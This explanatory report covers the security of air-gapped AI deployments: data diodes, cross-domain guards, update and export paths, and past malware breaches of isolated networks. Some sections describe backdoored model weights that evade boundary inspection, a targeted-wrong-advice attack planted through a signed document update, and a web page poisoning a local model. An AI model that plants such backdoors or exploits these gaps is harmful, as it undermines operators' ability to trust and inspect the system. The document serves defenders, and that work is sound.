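# Security of air-gapped AI deployments: how updates and data transfers undermine isolation

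## What an air gap is, and what an isolated AI system still needs from outside

An air gap is the absence of any physical network connection between a computer system and the networks outside it, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure isolate computers this way so that attackers on the internet have no network connection to them. Some of these organizations now run large language models on isolated computers. The models still need new software and documents from outside, and their answers have to reach people elsewhere.

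*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, contains the standard definition of an air gap. Two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and any logical connection "is not automated", meaning that people move the data by hand. In Shirey's example, a person carries a disk from one computer to another across a room. The definition does not make clear whether radio links are allowed. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of website certificates agree on rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) replied that only physical manipulation should be able to overcome the separation. A laptop with its Wi-Fi turned off in a menu fails that test because someone can turn it on again from the same menu.

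In work with separated networks, the high side is the more sensitive or trusted network and the low side is the less trusted one (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, 2019). Moving data from low to high is an import, and moving it from high to low is an export. "On-premises" implies much less isolation than "air-gapped", because it means only that an organisation runs the system on its own hardware, which may be connected to the open internet.

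### Five degrees of disconnection

There are many arrangements between a cloud chatbot and a fully isolated system, and "offline" covers several of them. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) sorts them into five "connectivity regimes". Both researchers work at securagen.ai, which sells software in this area, and they present the scheme as their own proposal rather than an established standard.

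| Regime | Link to the outside | Where the model runs | How updates arrive | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband | In the cloud, or split | Continuously, under the provider's control | Data in transit, trust in the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but speed or privacy favours local computing | Locally, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronisation | Leaks through the fallback |
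| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | Locally | In scheduled windows | Tampered or stale updates |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link | Locally | As signed files over controlled channels, one-way links included | The supply chain |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection | Locally, with everything loaded beforehand | By hand, with checks before activation | Covert channels, insiders, gaps in the audit trail |

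The distinction between C3 and C4 matters most here. A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis place a network that receives its updates through a permanent diode in C3, because they use "air-gapped" in the strict sense and a diode is a standing physical connection through which data flows without anyone carrying it. Many people would put such a network in C4, since it can send nothing back by that route. But in C4 a person handles every transfer, while in C3 a machine may import whatever its rules allow with nobody present.

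C4 is not safer than C3 in every respect, though. A USB stick used to bring in an update can also carry data out, whereas a diode passes data only one way. Official usage of "air gap" is also looser than the strict definition. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a cross-domain solution, a controlled set of filters, diodes and procedures between networks of different trust, as providing connectivity "across an air gap". A network with such equipment permanently in place no longer meets the strict definition. A buyer of an "air-gapped" product therefore still has to ask whether the supplier means C3 or C4.

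The likely route of attack changes along the scale. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis judge that the main danger at C0 and C1 is theft over the network, while at C3 and C4 it is the update supply chain, removable media, insiders and covert channels (physical side effects, such as heat or radio emission, that carry data out). Their argument is based on how the regimes work rather than on a count of incidents, but it is a strong one, because an attacker without a network connection has to use whatever else still goes in or out.

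### What an AI deployment consists of

Quite a lot still crosses the air gap, because a model is only one part of a working system. When a technician asks an isolated assistant how to replace a pump seal, the question goes to the inference server, the program that holds the model in memory and answers requests. If the system has a retrieval corpus (a store of documents such as maintenance manuals), a search program finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to it. That search usually relies on a second, smaller model, the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

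The tokenizer then cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed table. From those numbers, the server uses the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, to predict the next piece of text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A configuration file specifies how the model's layers fit together and what text format to use, and a standing prompt often supplies instructions. The system may also have an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour, for example to suit one agency's vocabulary.

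The hardware underneath needs drivers, which let the operating system use the graphics processors that do the arithmetic, and firmware, which is the code inside the processors, disks and network cards. If the deployment includes agent tools, the model can run code, query a database or change a file as well as write text.

These parts go out of date at different rates. The weights can keep working unchanged for years, but their knowledge stops at the date of training, and newer models can do more. New weights normally have to be brought in with a matching tokenizer and configuration. A new embedding model makes the old search index useless until someone rebuilds it. The corpus goes out of date fastest because manuals, regulations and orders keep changing. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that bringing in new documents and a new index is often the only workable way for a site with no connection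 to keep its assistant up to date.

Server software, drivers and firmware need patches because people keep finding flaws in them. Ollama, for example, is a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that versions before 0.17.1 had a flaw that let strangers read contents of the server's memory. An isolated copy keeps such a flaw until somebody carries in the new version. The gap keeps internet attackers away from the flaw, but not a malicious user inside. Manual updating is tedious, and TechTarget's *air gapping* lists it among the reasons air gaps are disappearing. Agent tools need updates too. Somebody also has to carry in the list of signing keys the supplier has revoked, because the isolated side can't look it up.

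Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared shipping several of these items to a disconnected site. The entries below are their qualitative judgements, not measurements.

| What comes in | Typical size | Can a person review it? | Can the site withdraw it? | Suitable for an air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model weights | Gigabytes | No | Only by going back a version | Marginally, by offline transfer |
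| Adapters | Megabytes | No | Yes, one at a time | Possibly, by controlled transfer |
| Document packs with their search index | Depends on the content | Partly: the documents yes, the embeddings no | Yes, pack by pack | Yes |
| Prompts and policy rules | Kilobytes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The largest item in this table is the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and no inspector can tell from reading those numbers what the model will do. A reviewer can read a manual, but perhaps not all of them if there are ten thousand.

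Traffic in the other direction is smaller but harder to do without. The model's answers leave as reports, translations or code, or in the memory of someone who repeats them. Logs leave when the supplier needs them to diagnose a fault. Failed disks may leave for repair or disposal with data still on them. Fine-tuned weights may leave if an organisation trains a model on its own records at one site and wants to use it at another. Because weights can reveal pieces of their training text, a model trained on secret documents is best treated as secret too. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite this extraction risk as a reason against shipping weights.

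### Who runs isolated models now

The largest announced programme belongs to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names two environments, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Level 7, the most stringent, covers cloud environments for top secret or otherwise highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

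These agreements did not mean that the models were already running on the classified networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had authorisation for those networks, and the department's announcement did not explain how updates would reach them. Anthropic's models had previously run there through a partnership with the software company Palantir, until a dispute over permitted uses led the department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Frequent releases from eight suppliers also create pressure to keep importing updates. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the models "are evolving and updating at lightspeed" and that Pentagon users should be able to choose among them.

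A classified network cut off from the internet can be far bigger than a few machines in a locked room, because an air gap describes a boundary and sets no limit on what lies behind it. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in its first five months. That figure covers only the unclassified version, but Andrew Mapes, a senior AI official at the department, told Federal News Network of plans to extend the platform to Levels 6 and 7 and to give service members, civilians and contractors access to more models. Every added user is one more person who may upload a document, take an answer out of the network or make a mistake. Many classified networks also probably belong in C3 rather than C4, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists feeding bulk data into a classified network among the ordinary uses of cross-domain equipment.

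A second kind of customer wants to own the model outright. According to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir unveils engine for deploying NVIDIA Nemotron*, Palantir announced a product on 29 June 2026 that runs NVIDIA's openly downloadable Nemotron models for US government agencies and infrastructure operators. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promises that agencies can train these models on their own data at air-gapped sites, keep the resulting weights, and continue improving the models there with feedback from daily use. This is a vendor's description of its own offering, and there is no deployment to examine yet.

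If it works as described, it removes one crossing, because the improved weights are produced on the high side and don't have to come from a supplier. The other crossings remain, since the base model came from outside and its successor will too. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, lists four Palantir products in the software stack, with NVIDIA's enterprise suite as an optional addition, all of which will need patches.

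### On-premises does not mean isolated

Many more organisations run models on their own hardware without an air gap, and plenty of them have less separation than they probably think. The security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 Ollama servers open to anyone. Cornelißen reports that on 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models contained signs that strangers had accessed the server. On 1,817 servers, the list included models loaded from a bare numerical internet address, which a careful administrator would not use to install software. Some of the signs dated from June and were still there in November.

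By default, a fresh installation of Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine. It asks for no password, so if someone changes one setting to let a colleague connect, the whole internet may be able to connect too. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, can expose Ollama less obviously. Ollama's own Docker example opens the port to other machines by default, and Cornelißen points out that Docker routes this traffic past a widely used Linux firewall tool. The port can therefore be reachable even if an administrator has set a firewall rule to block it.

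Older counts are larger. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February 2026 and warned that in some cases a visitor could copy an owner's fine-tuned weights. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 distinct servers over 293 days. More than a third of them appeared exactly once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. Because these counts measured different things in different ways, the lower November figure is not evidence that owners are closing their servers.

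The number of AI systems reachable from the internet is growing. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys counted nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. Visible systems aren't necessarily vulnerable, and many of the machines in these scans are in homes or rented cloud space. The counts show that a self-hosted system isn't necessarily isolated, but they aren't evidence that air gaps leak. Even a server that accepts only local requests may be reachable from outside. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a web page open on the same computer could plant lasting instructions in a local model.

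Outbound connections are harder to count, because a scan from outside finds only machines that accept incoming connections. In the November data, 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, so a question to that model would leave the server. Rapid7 sent no questions to the models and can't tell how many owners had signed in to use the cloud service.

Ordinary business software can also connect to its supplier. Licence checks contact the supplier's server to confirm that the customer has paid. Telemetry sends back usage figures and crash reports, which may include fragments of the data the program was processing. Remote support lets the supplier's engineer log in to the customer's machine, sometimes with administrator privileges. A deployment can have all of these connections and still be on-premises.

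An owner can switch such features off, and Ollama has a setting that disables its cloud models. But the software itself enforces these settings, and an update can change them. Removing the network cable blocks the connections without relying on the software. People must then do by hand each transfer that used to be automatic. Somebody has to bring in the licence as a file, and somebody has to read the crash report, clear it for release and carry it out.

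### Sabotage needs a way in, theft also needs a way out

The attacker to plan for has no network route to the high side. This attacker can still tamper with something on the low side that people will later carry across, such as a software package at the supplier, a set of weights on a download site, or a document bound for the corpus. Insiders may also help, willingly or not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of threat actors includes authorised users who leak data by accident, deceived insiders, state-sponsored groups, and anyone with access to the supply chain.

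What such an attacker can achieve depends on which directions data can move. The Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes between two kinds of harm. Damage to the high side's integrity or availability requires only a path from low to high, while loss of its secrets requires a path from high to low. An outsider who wants secrets generally needs both paths, one to get malicious software in and the other to get the data out. An insider who already has access needs only the path out.

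Sabotaging an isolated model is therefore easier than stealing from it, because the attacker doesn't need to get anything back out. A bad update can wipe files, make the assistant fail at a critical moment, or make it give wrong advice on one chosen subject. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis produced such targeted wrong advice on a device without network access, using only passages planted in a validly signed document update. Without a return path, however, the attacker cannot correct mistakes or see whether the update went live, and so must fix the target and timing in advance.

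Whether an attacker can steal data depends as much on its size as on whether there is a way out. A 32-byte encryption key can be hidden in the spacing of a single exported report, but moving the 140 gigabytes of a large model takes a disk, a fast link or a long time. Limiting how much data may leave therefore protects the model's weights far better than it protects a password, but it does not prevent sabotage. Neither does a data diode that only lets data in, because it blocks the return path but still admits a malicious update.

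## Removable media, data diodes and cross-domain solutions

Data can reach an isolated network on removable media (USB sticks, portable disks, DVDs), through a data diode, or through a guard, a machine that inspects each item and passes on only what its rules allow. Cross-domain solutions usually combine diodes with guards. Governments developed this equipment mostly for formatted messages and office files. It can move a large language model in minutes, but most of its checks work only on files whose contents a person or program can interpret.

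### Who sets the rules

The most detailed public guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Its *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) explains the principles, and its *Information security manual*, last revised in June 2026, turns them into numbered requirements.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed standard designs, which it calls patterns, including one for importing information from an untrusted source without letting malware in. Vendors still cite that pattern, but the NCSC issued new guidance in May 2026, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the old import and export ones. In the introduction to the new guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the NCSC rejects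 the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. It asks designers to work out which data has to flow where, and what could go wrong on each route.

The American requirements, called "Raise the Bar", apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those sold for export, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page. The documents are on restricted government sites, so outsiders know them mainly from briefings and sales brochures. In one such briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Defense Department official Burhan Adam (2024) explained that the NSA revises the requirements every year, runs a laboratory testing programme, and keeps a list of the products that agencies may deploy. Building a new product takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

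### One manual, from download to release

Suppose a pump manufacturer publishes a revised maintenance manual as a PDF, and a site wants to add it to the retrieval corpus of its isolated assistant. Sites arrange the stages differently, but the guidance describes roughly this sequence.

Somebody on the low side downloads the manual and checks where it came from. If the file has a digital signature or a checksum, the Australian Signals Directorate's gateway rules (2026) require the filter to validate it. Validation catches a file that somebody swapped or altered along the way. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the manufacturer's systems, because the malicious file will then have a valid signature.

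Next, the filter scans the import. It compares each file's extension with its actual type, so a program renamed to look like a PDF fails. It decrypts encrypted files and unpacks archives, because either could hide malicious content, and it limits the memory and disk space used for unpacking so that an archive designed to exhaust them can't crash it. Several antivirus engines then examine the contents. If the import includes an executable, a sandbox (a sealed test machine) runs it and monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Under the Australian rules, the filter blocks any file that is malicious or that it can't inspect, and holds suspicious files for a person to review.

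Antivirus software mostly recognises attacks that somebody has seen before, and a capable state attacker can prepare a new one. Converting the file can remove some new attacks without having to recognise them. The filter turns the PDF into plain text or a series of images, and any script or malformed structure in the original is left behind. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), judges that changing the format destroys most malicious active content. A related technique, content disarm and reconstruction, takes a file apart, discards whatever doesn't fit the format's specification and builds a clean file from the rest. Conversion to plain text also removes the exploded diagram of the pump, which the technician may need.

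The converter becomes a target itself because it has to read complicated files from untrusted sources. Everfox, which sells this kind of equipment, points out that an attacker might exploit a flaw in how a checker handles invalid PDF data. The British pattern reduces this risk by separating two jobs, "transform" and "verify". Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a version in which software transforms the file into a simpler format and a programmable chip checks the result before transfer. An attacker who takes over the converter still has to get its output past the chip, and checking a simple format exposes much less to attack than reading a PDF does.

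In an ordinary network transfer, the receiving computer confirms what has arrived and asks again for what has not. A data diode carries data in only one direction, so it can't return those replies. Equipment on the less trusted "low" side therefore ends the original connection and sends only the contents onwards in a one-way stream. This step, called a protocol break, also stops malformed network traffic from the low side from going any further.

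Equipment on the high side checks the manual again. To detect damage in transit, it compares the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) with the one the sender supplied. It also checks that the file has the expected structure and that the right filters have processed it. Raise the Bar uses the acronym RAIN for how filters should work. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists "redundant", "always-invoked" and "non-bypassable" among its principles, and Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* describes it as using two independent filters for each type of data. If the two filters come from different developers, a flaw in one is less likely to let a file through.

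Finally, staff release the manual, add it to the corpus and rebuild the search index. Under the Australian guidance, users should know that such data came from outside and may be unsafe. A log records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. For secret and top secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's data-transfer rules (2026) require staff to verify the whole log at least once a month. A manual that gives the wrong torque for a bolt passes all of these stages, because the wrong number is still valid text.

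### What media, diodes and guards guarantee

| Method | What it guarantees | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Nothing moves by this route unless a person carries it | That data moves in only one direction, or that the contents are safe |
| Data diode | Nothing flows backwards through that link | That the contents are safe, or that they arrived |
| Guard | Each item meets the written rules, if the guard works properly | That an item which meets the rules is harmless |

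Removable media are the only way to transfer data under the strict definition of an air gap. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that moving media from one system to another briefly bridges the gap. An advantage of this method is that attackers have no standing connection to probe. But a USB stick carried straight from one machine to the other bypasses the filters, audit records and origin checks of a full cross-domain solution, and malware has crossed air gaps on USB drives. Adam lists fewer infections and fewer leaks from removable media among the reasons to buy a cross-domain solution. A permanent connection with good controls can therefore be safer than the strict air gap it replaces. The Directorate expects a poorly controlled connection to undo much of the benefit of isolation.

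*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a theoretical paper on containment, describes an air gap as a schedule of transfers. Defenders carry the media, so they decide when outside data arrives and can inspect it every time. Spacing the transfers further apart reduces the work of inspection. In the paper's analysis, a site is still exposed to inspection that comes too late and to channels that nobody listed. Unlisted channels are probably harder to deal with, since a site can't schedule inspections of a connection it doesn't know it has.

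A diode gives a much firmer guarantee, and the hardware can be simple. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape so it could not send light back. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. A firewall that allows traffic in only one direction is less secure than a diode, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can rewrite its rules.

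Two classic models of information flow explain what a data diode protects in each direction. An inward diode stops information from leaving a system, so according to the Bell–LaPadula model, the system's secrets stay secret even after an attacker has compromised it. An outward diode stops a trusted system from receiving anything from less trusted ones, so according to the Biba model, they can't corrupt it. A power station that only needs to send readings to head office can use an outward diode and let nothing in. An AI deployment that receives updates through an inward diode lacks the protection Biba describes, so the diode doesn't stop those updates from corrupting it.

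Most AI deployments also need to send answers out. The usual design for two-way transfer has two physically separate paths, each with its own diode and filters. The Australian Signals Directorate says a diode makes it harder for an attacker to break in and steal data over the same network path. With two diodes pointing in opposite directions, the attacker can come in by one path and take data out by the other, so the pair doesn't give the protection that either diode would give alone. The network then depends on the filters on each path for protection.

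The guard does that filtering. Adam says that a firewall closes doors that are normally open, while a cross-domain solution opens doors that are normally closed. A cross-domain solution allows few services and checks the content of each item, whereas a firewall mainly checks network packets. But a guard is a computer running complicated software, and its assurance weakens as the data gets more complicated. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) notes that gateways with separate paths to highly classified systems generally handle only highly structured formal messages. A filter can check every field of such a message against a short list of permitted values, but it can't check a manual that way, let alone a model.

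Another kind of cross-domain solution, the access type, shows a low-side desktop on a high-side user's screen. It sends the picture up and the keystrokes and mouse movements down, without moving any files. An organisation could use one to reach an internet-connected model instead of importing it, but every question would be an export from the high side, and the user typing it may forget which network the window belongs to. The Australian guidance lists typing into the wrong domain as a risk.

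### Why model weights fit this equipment badly

If the site sends a set of weights down the same route as the manual, the filter's early stages can still validate a signature, confirm the file type and search for known malware. But keyword checks find nothing useful in billions of numbers. The Australian rules recommend manual inspection, particularly for multimedia and content-rich files, but it does not work for weights. A person reading one weight per second would need about 2,200 years to read a 70-billion-weight model, and reading the weights would not show them how the model behaves.

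Changing the file format removes one danger. Some widely used model formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, adapted content disarm and reconstruction to such files. Their tool reads the file while blocking any function the site's policy doesn't allow, then writes a clean copy, which can be in the SafeTensors format. They report that it disarmed all the malicious files they tested, including real ones from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A SafeTensors file consists of a short header and raw numbers, and according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading one cannot run arbitrary code. A filter can also check the file quite strictly, for example by confirming that the header describes exactly as many numbers as the file contains.

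Conversion leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it preserves everything the model has learned, including any backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present). Conversion works on the manual because the dangerous part, such as a script, is separate from the part the technician needs. A model's wanted and unwanted behaviour are in the same weights, so no converter can keep one and leave out the other.

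Attackers can hide data in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Gilkarov and Dubin describe earlier work that destroys this data by changing random bits or rounding the weights to fewer digits. But rounding leaves the model's behaviour much the same, so a learned backdoor may well survive. Gilkarov and Dubin's own protection scrambles the weights for storage and verifies them on loading. It can detect tampering after the scrambling, but a model that was already malicious when it arrived would pass verification.

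Conversion also invalidates the supplier's signature, because it changes the file. The site has to check the signature before conversion and then sign the converted file itself. The high side then has to trust the low-side conversion machine, which makes that machine a valuable target for attackers.

The Australian rule that blocks files which "cannot be inspected" is hard to apply to models. A SafeTensors file easily passes if inspection means checking the format, but no large model would pass if it means establishing what the content will do. Any site that imports models has in practice settled for checking the format, whether or not it documented that decision.

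Software updates raise a similar problem. GCSB requires New Zealand agencies to block all executables and active content from entering classified domains. Taken literally, this rule blocks the inference server and every graphics driver, so an agency running a model needs a separately approved route for software. Australia allows executables in after a sandbox has run them. However, a sandbox without graphics processors can test little of a graphics driver, and malicious code can stay inactive until it leaves the sandbox.

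Everfox's webinar *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer* covers bringing models into classified environments as SafeTensors or GGUF files, two common model formats. It also proposes using one model to monitor another once they are inside, which suggests that the vendor doesn't expect inspection at the boundary to be enough.

### Transfer takes minutes, inspection takes longer

A large model can cross a data diode in minutes. At a full 1 gigabit per second, a 70-billion-weight model of 140 gigabytes (1,120 gigabits) takes about 19 minutes to transfer. Owl Cyber Defense (2023) advertises cross-domain products rated at up to 10 gigabits per second, which would cut the time to under two minutes.

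Actual transfers are somewhat slower, because the receiver can't send requests for missing packets. Story and den Besten sent one-gigabit test files through their diode many thousands of times. Almost all the losses happened because the receiving program couldn't keep up. For their simplest program, running on Linux without administrator privileges, the fastest reliable setting they recommended was 500 megabits per second. At that rate the 140-gigabyte model takes about 37 minutes.

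Small failure rates matter more for a model than for a smaller file such as a manual. In one test at 750 megabits per second, 99.99% of the one-gigabit transfers succeeded. A model is 1,120 times as large, so if losses struck each gigabit independently, about one attempt in nine would fail. With netcat, a common networking tool which has no protection against loss, only 93.89% of the one-gigabit transfers succeeded. At that rate, a whole model would almost never arrive intact. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, sends each block of data twice and finishes with a hash so that the receiver can detect errors. Sending a whole model twice takes about 37 minutes at full speed. If the hash doesn't match, someone has to notify the low side by another route, because the diode carries data only one way.

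The whole transfer of the model file can be done within about an hour. The automatic checks (hashes, format validation, antivirus) then reread the file several times. Finding out how the model behaves takes the longest, and the only practical way to do it is to run the model. That requires an isolated test machine with enough graphics memory for the model, which a document-scanning station doesn't have.

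If the site asks the model 10,000 test questions and each answer takes ten seconds, running them one after another takes about 28 hours, though more hardware can shorten that. If a person spends one minute judging each answer, the review takes another 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A faster diode would save only a few minutes of the total. The reviewers may still miss a backdoor, because the test questions may not contain its trigger. The next version of the model has to go through the tests again.

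The equipment may also need changes. Cross-domain solutions should monitor the size and volume of traffic and act when it exceeds set limits, and limits suited to office documents would presumably block a 140-gigabyte file. US rules require a modified cross-domain solution to go back to a certified laboratory for testing. Support for a new model format could therefore arrive well after the format has become popular, and in the meantime users will ask to bypass the cross-domain solution.

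### Exports need permission as well as a scan

Import checks mainly look for files that could do harm, while export checks look for information the recipient has no right to see, which even a harmless file may contain. Exports therefore pass through a separate set of filters.

Australian data-transfer rules require a trustworthy source to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a secret or top secret system. For a manual export, staff validate the signature, look for unsuitable classification markings and search all the text for keywords. Anything that fails these checks is quarantined. The trustworthy source can be a person or a software service that the chief information security officer has approved, so release could be automated, which would tempt operators of a busy AI system.

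Labels work best on formatted messages, where one field holds the classification and the guard compares it with what the destination may receive. An assistant's answer has no reliable label unless the system adds one. If the assistant summarises a secret report in new words, the summary may not contain the original marking or any word on the keyword list. The Australian guidance warns that keyword filtering alone won't stop deliberate theft. There are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other data, so a cross-domain solution that handles complex files can only reduce the amount that leaks.

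Human review has limits too. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that people are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. Language models produce a lot of long text quickly, and a reviewer who approves two hundred reports a day is mostly relying on the filter rather than reading them properly.

New Zealand's GCSB also forbids gateways that let data flow directly from a top secret network to anything below secret, or from a secret network to an unclassified one. An answer generated on a top secret system and meant for an unclassified audience must therefore cross several boundaries, and a trusted person must authorise its export from each classified domain.

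### How a controlled crossing becomes an ordinary connection

Transfer equipment has flaws of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate (2022) has seen attackers increasingly target edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect networks. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* argues for hardware separation on the grounds that firewalls and remote-access gateways are fragile. Scanners also fail, and Gilkarov and Dubin describe research that found four ways past the checks Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, some of which put the harmful part in places the scanner didn't cover.

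There is much less published evidence about government-grade guards. Defence agencies operate most of them, and outside researchers can rarely get one to test, so the lack of published flaws is weak evidence about their quality.

Adam said that a cross-domain solution, or guard, also needs regular patching throughout the life of the system around it, and that the vendor supplies all the updates. An attacker who compromised this update channel could weaken the guard's inspection of everything else that passes through it. The Australian guidance therefore recommends patches with an assured origin, taken from the most trusted network where possible.

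Exceptions to filter rules probably do more everyday damage than clever attacks, although nobody has counted. When a filter rejects an archive containing an urgent patch, an administrator may add a rule to let that type of file through. If the rule stays, every later file of that type crosses unchecked. Model files are prone to such exceptions because they are huge, urgently needed and hard to filter. The Australian rules require testing after every configuration change and at least every six months, which should catch a forgotten exception if the testers know it was meant to be temporary.

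Administrative access can also bypass the diode and the filters. It is convenient to configure the low-side servers, the guard and the high-side servers from one laptop, but if that laptop connects to both networks, it creates a two-way path between them. The Australian Signals Directorate requires administrators to manage gateways over a secure path isolated from every connected network. It also requires the high side's administrators or an agreed third party to manage components that both sides share, and duties to be divided so that nobody can change the whole chain alone. Shared login, timekeeping and monitoring systems need the same care, because an attacker can use them to reach the guard indirectly.

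Story and den Besten's laboratory setup shows how easily a path around a data diode can appear. Besides the diode, they connected the two computers with an ordinary network cable so that the sender could control the receiver and automate the tests, and they connected both machines to the campus network. This was sensible for measuring packet loss, but the cable would have made the diode pointless at a site that had bought it for security.

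## How air-gapped networks have been breached

Attackers have got malware into air-gapped networks many times, and in nearly every publicly known case a person carried it in on a USB drive. The victims include an embassy, several armed forces and a uranium enrichment plant. Most of the attackers wanted documents, which they usually took out on USB drives too.

### Seventeen toolkits in fifteen years

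The fullest study of these attacks is *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET. *Jumping the Air Gap* compares 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) that attackers built for isolated networks over about 15 years. It relies mainly on analyses that more than ten organisations had already published. For three of the frameworks, ESET had no samples, only descriptions in Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017.

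ESET's study included only malware with a hidden, offline way of communicating between the isolated computer and the attacker, so every framework in it could get data out. The finding that all 17 were built for espionage is therefore less surprising. Malware that entered an isolated network, wiped the disks and sent nothing back would have been excluded.

All 17 frameworks used USB drives to cross the air gap, and all of them attacked Windows. At least 13 relied on malicious shortcut files or autorun files to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from it. A shortcut is a file that opens something else, and it can have any icon, so a user who thinks they are opening a folder may be starting a program. An autorun file told older versions of Windows what to start when someone plugged in a drive. Flaws in Windows also let some shortcuts run the attacker's code without a click, as soon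 as the folder containing them was on screen. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in its handling of shortcuts in the decade before the study.

Most of the frameworks let the attacker work remotely. The attacker first infected an internet-connected computer, often by email, and the malware there waited for someone to plug in a drive that would later be used on the isolated network. ESET calls these frameworks "connected". The rarer "offline" frameworks involved no internet-connected computer. The evidence suggested that a person on site prepared the drive, ran the malware and collected the stolen files.

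About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their malware had a preset job, usually collecting certain kinds of file, which the attacker couldn't change afterwards. The others could also receive commands, although most accepted only a few, such as an order to copy files whose names matched a pattern. Sending commands lets an attacker look around before deciding what to steal, instead of guessing in advance what will be worth taking.

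ESET attributes every framework to advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's name for skilled, patient attackers who usually work for a state. This fits the difficulty of the work, since the attackers have to write software for a network they can't see and wait days or weeks for each reply. The record therefore includes little about ordinary criminals.

### Agent.btz, Stuxnet and GoldenJackal

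In 2008, a worm called Agent.btz, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, got into the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that it started with an infected flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm spread unnoticed on classified and unclassified systems. Lynn described it as a foothold from which data could be sent to servers under foreign control, but did not say that any data had been sent. Some researchers attribute the worm to Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group, but ESET notes that others are unconvinced.

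*Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) traces the Pentagon's fourteen months of embarrassment to flash drives from a neighbouring stall. The clean-up was the expensive part of the breach. Turning off autorun would have blocked the main way the worm, Agent.btz, spread. A single drive can bring a worm into an isolated network, where it can then spread across thousands of computers.

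Stuxnet did not need a connection out of the plant's network to do its damage. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its makers could not control it once it was inside, so they had built their knowledge of the plant's equipment into the program. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, about a year after its best-known version was released. Symantec later identified an older version that had been in circulation by 2007.

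Installing patches promptly would not have kept Stuxnet out, because Microsoft did not yet know about the Windows shortcut flaw it exploited. Antivirus software didn't detect it either. Removing the USB ports would have stopped it from entering on a USB drive, but would have inconvenienced the engineers who used them.

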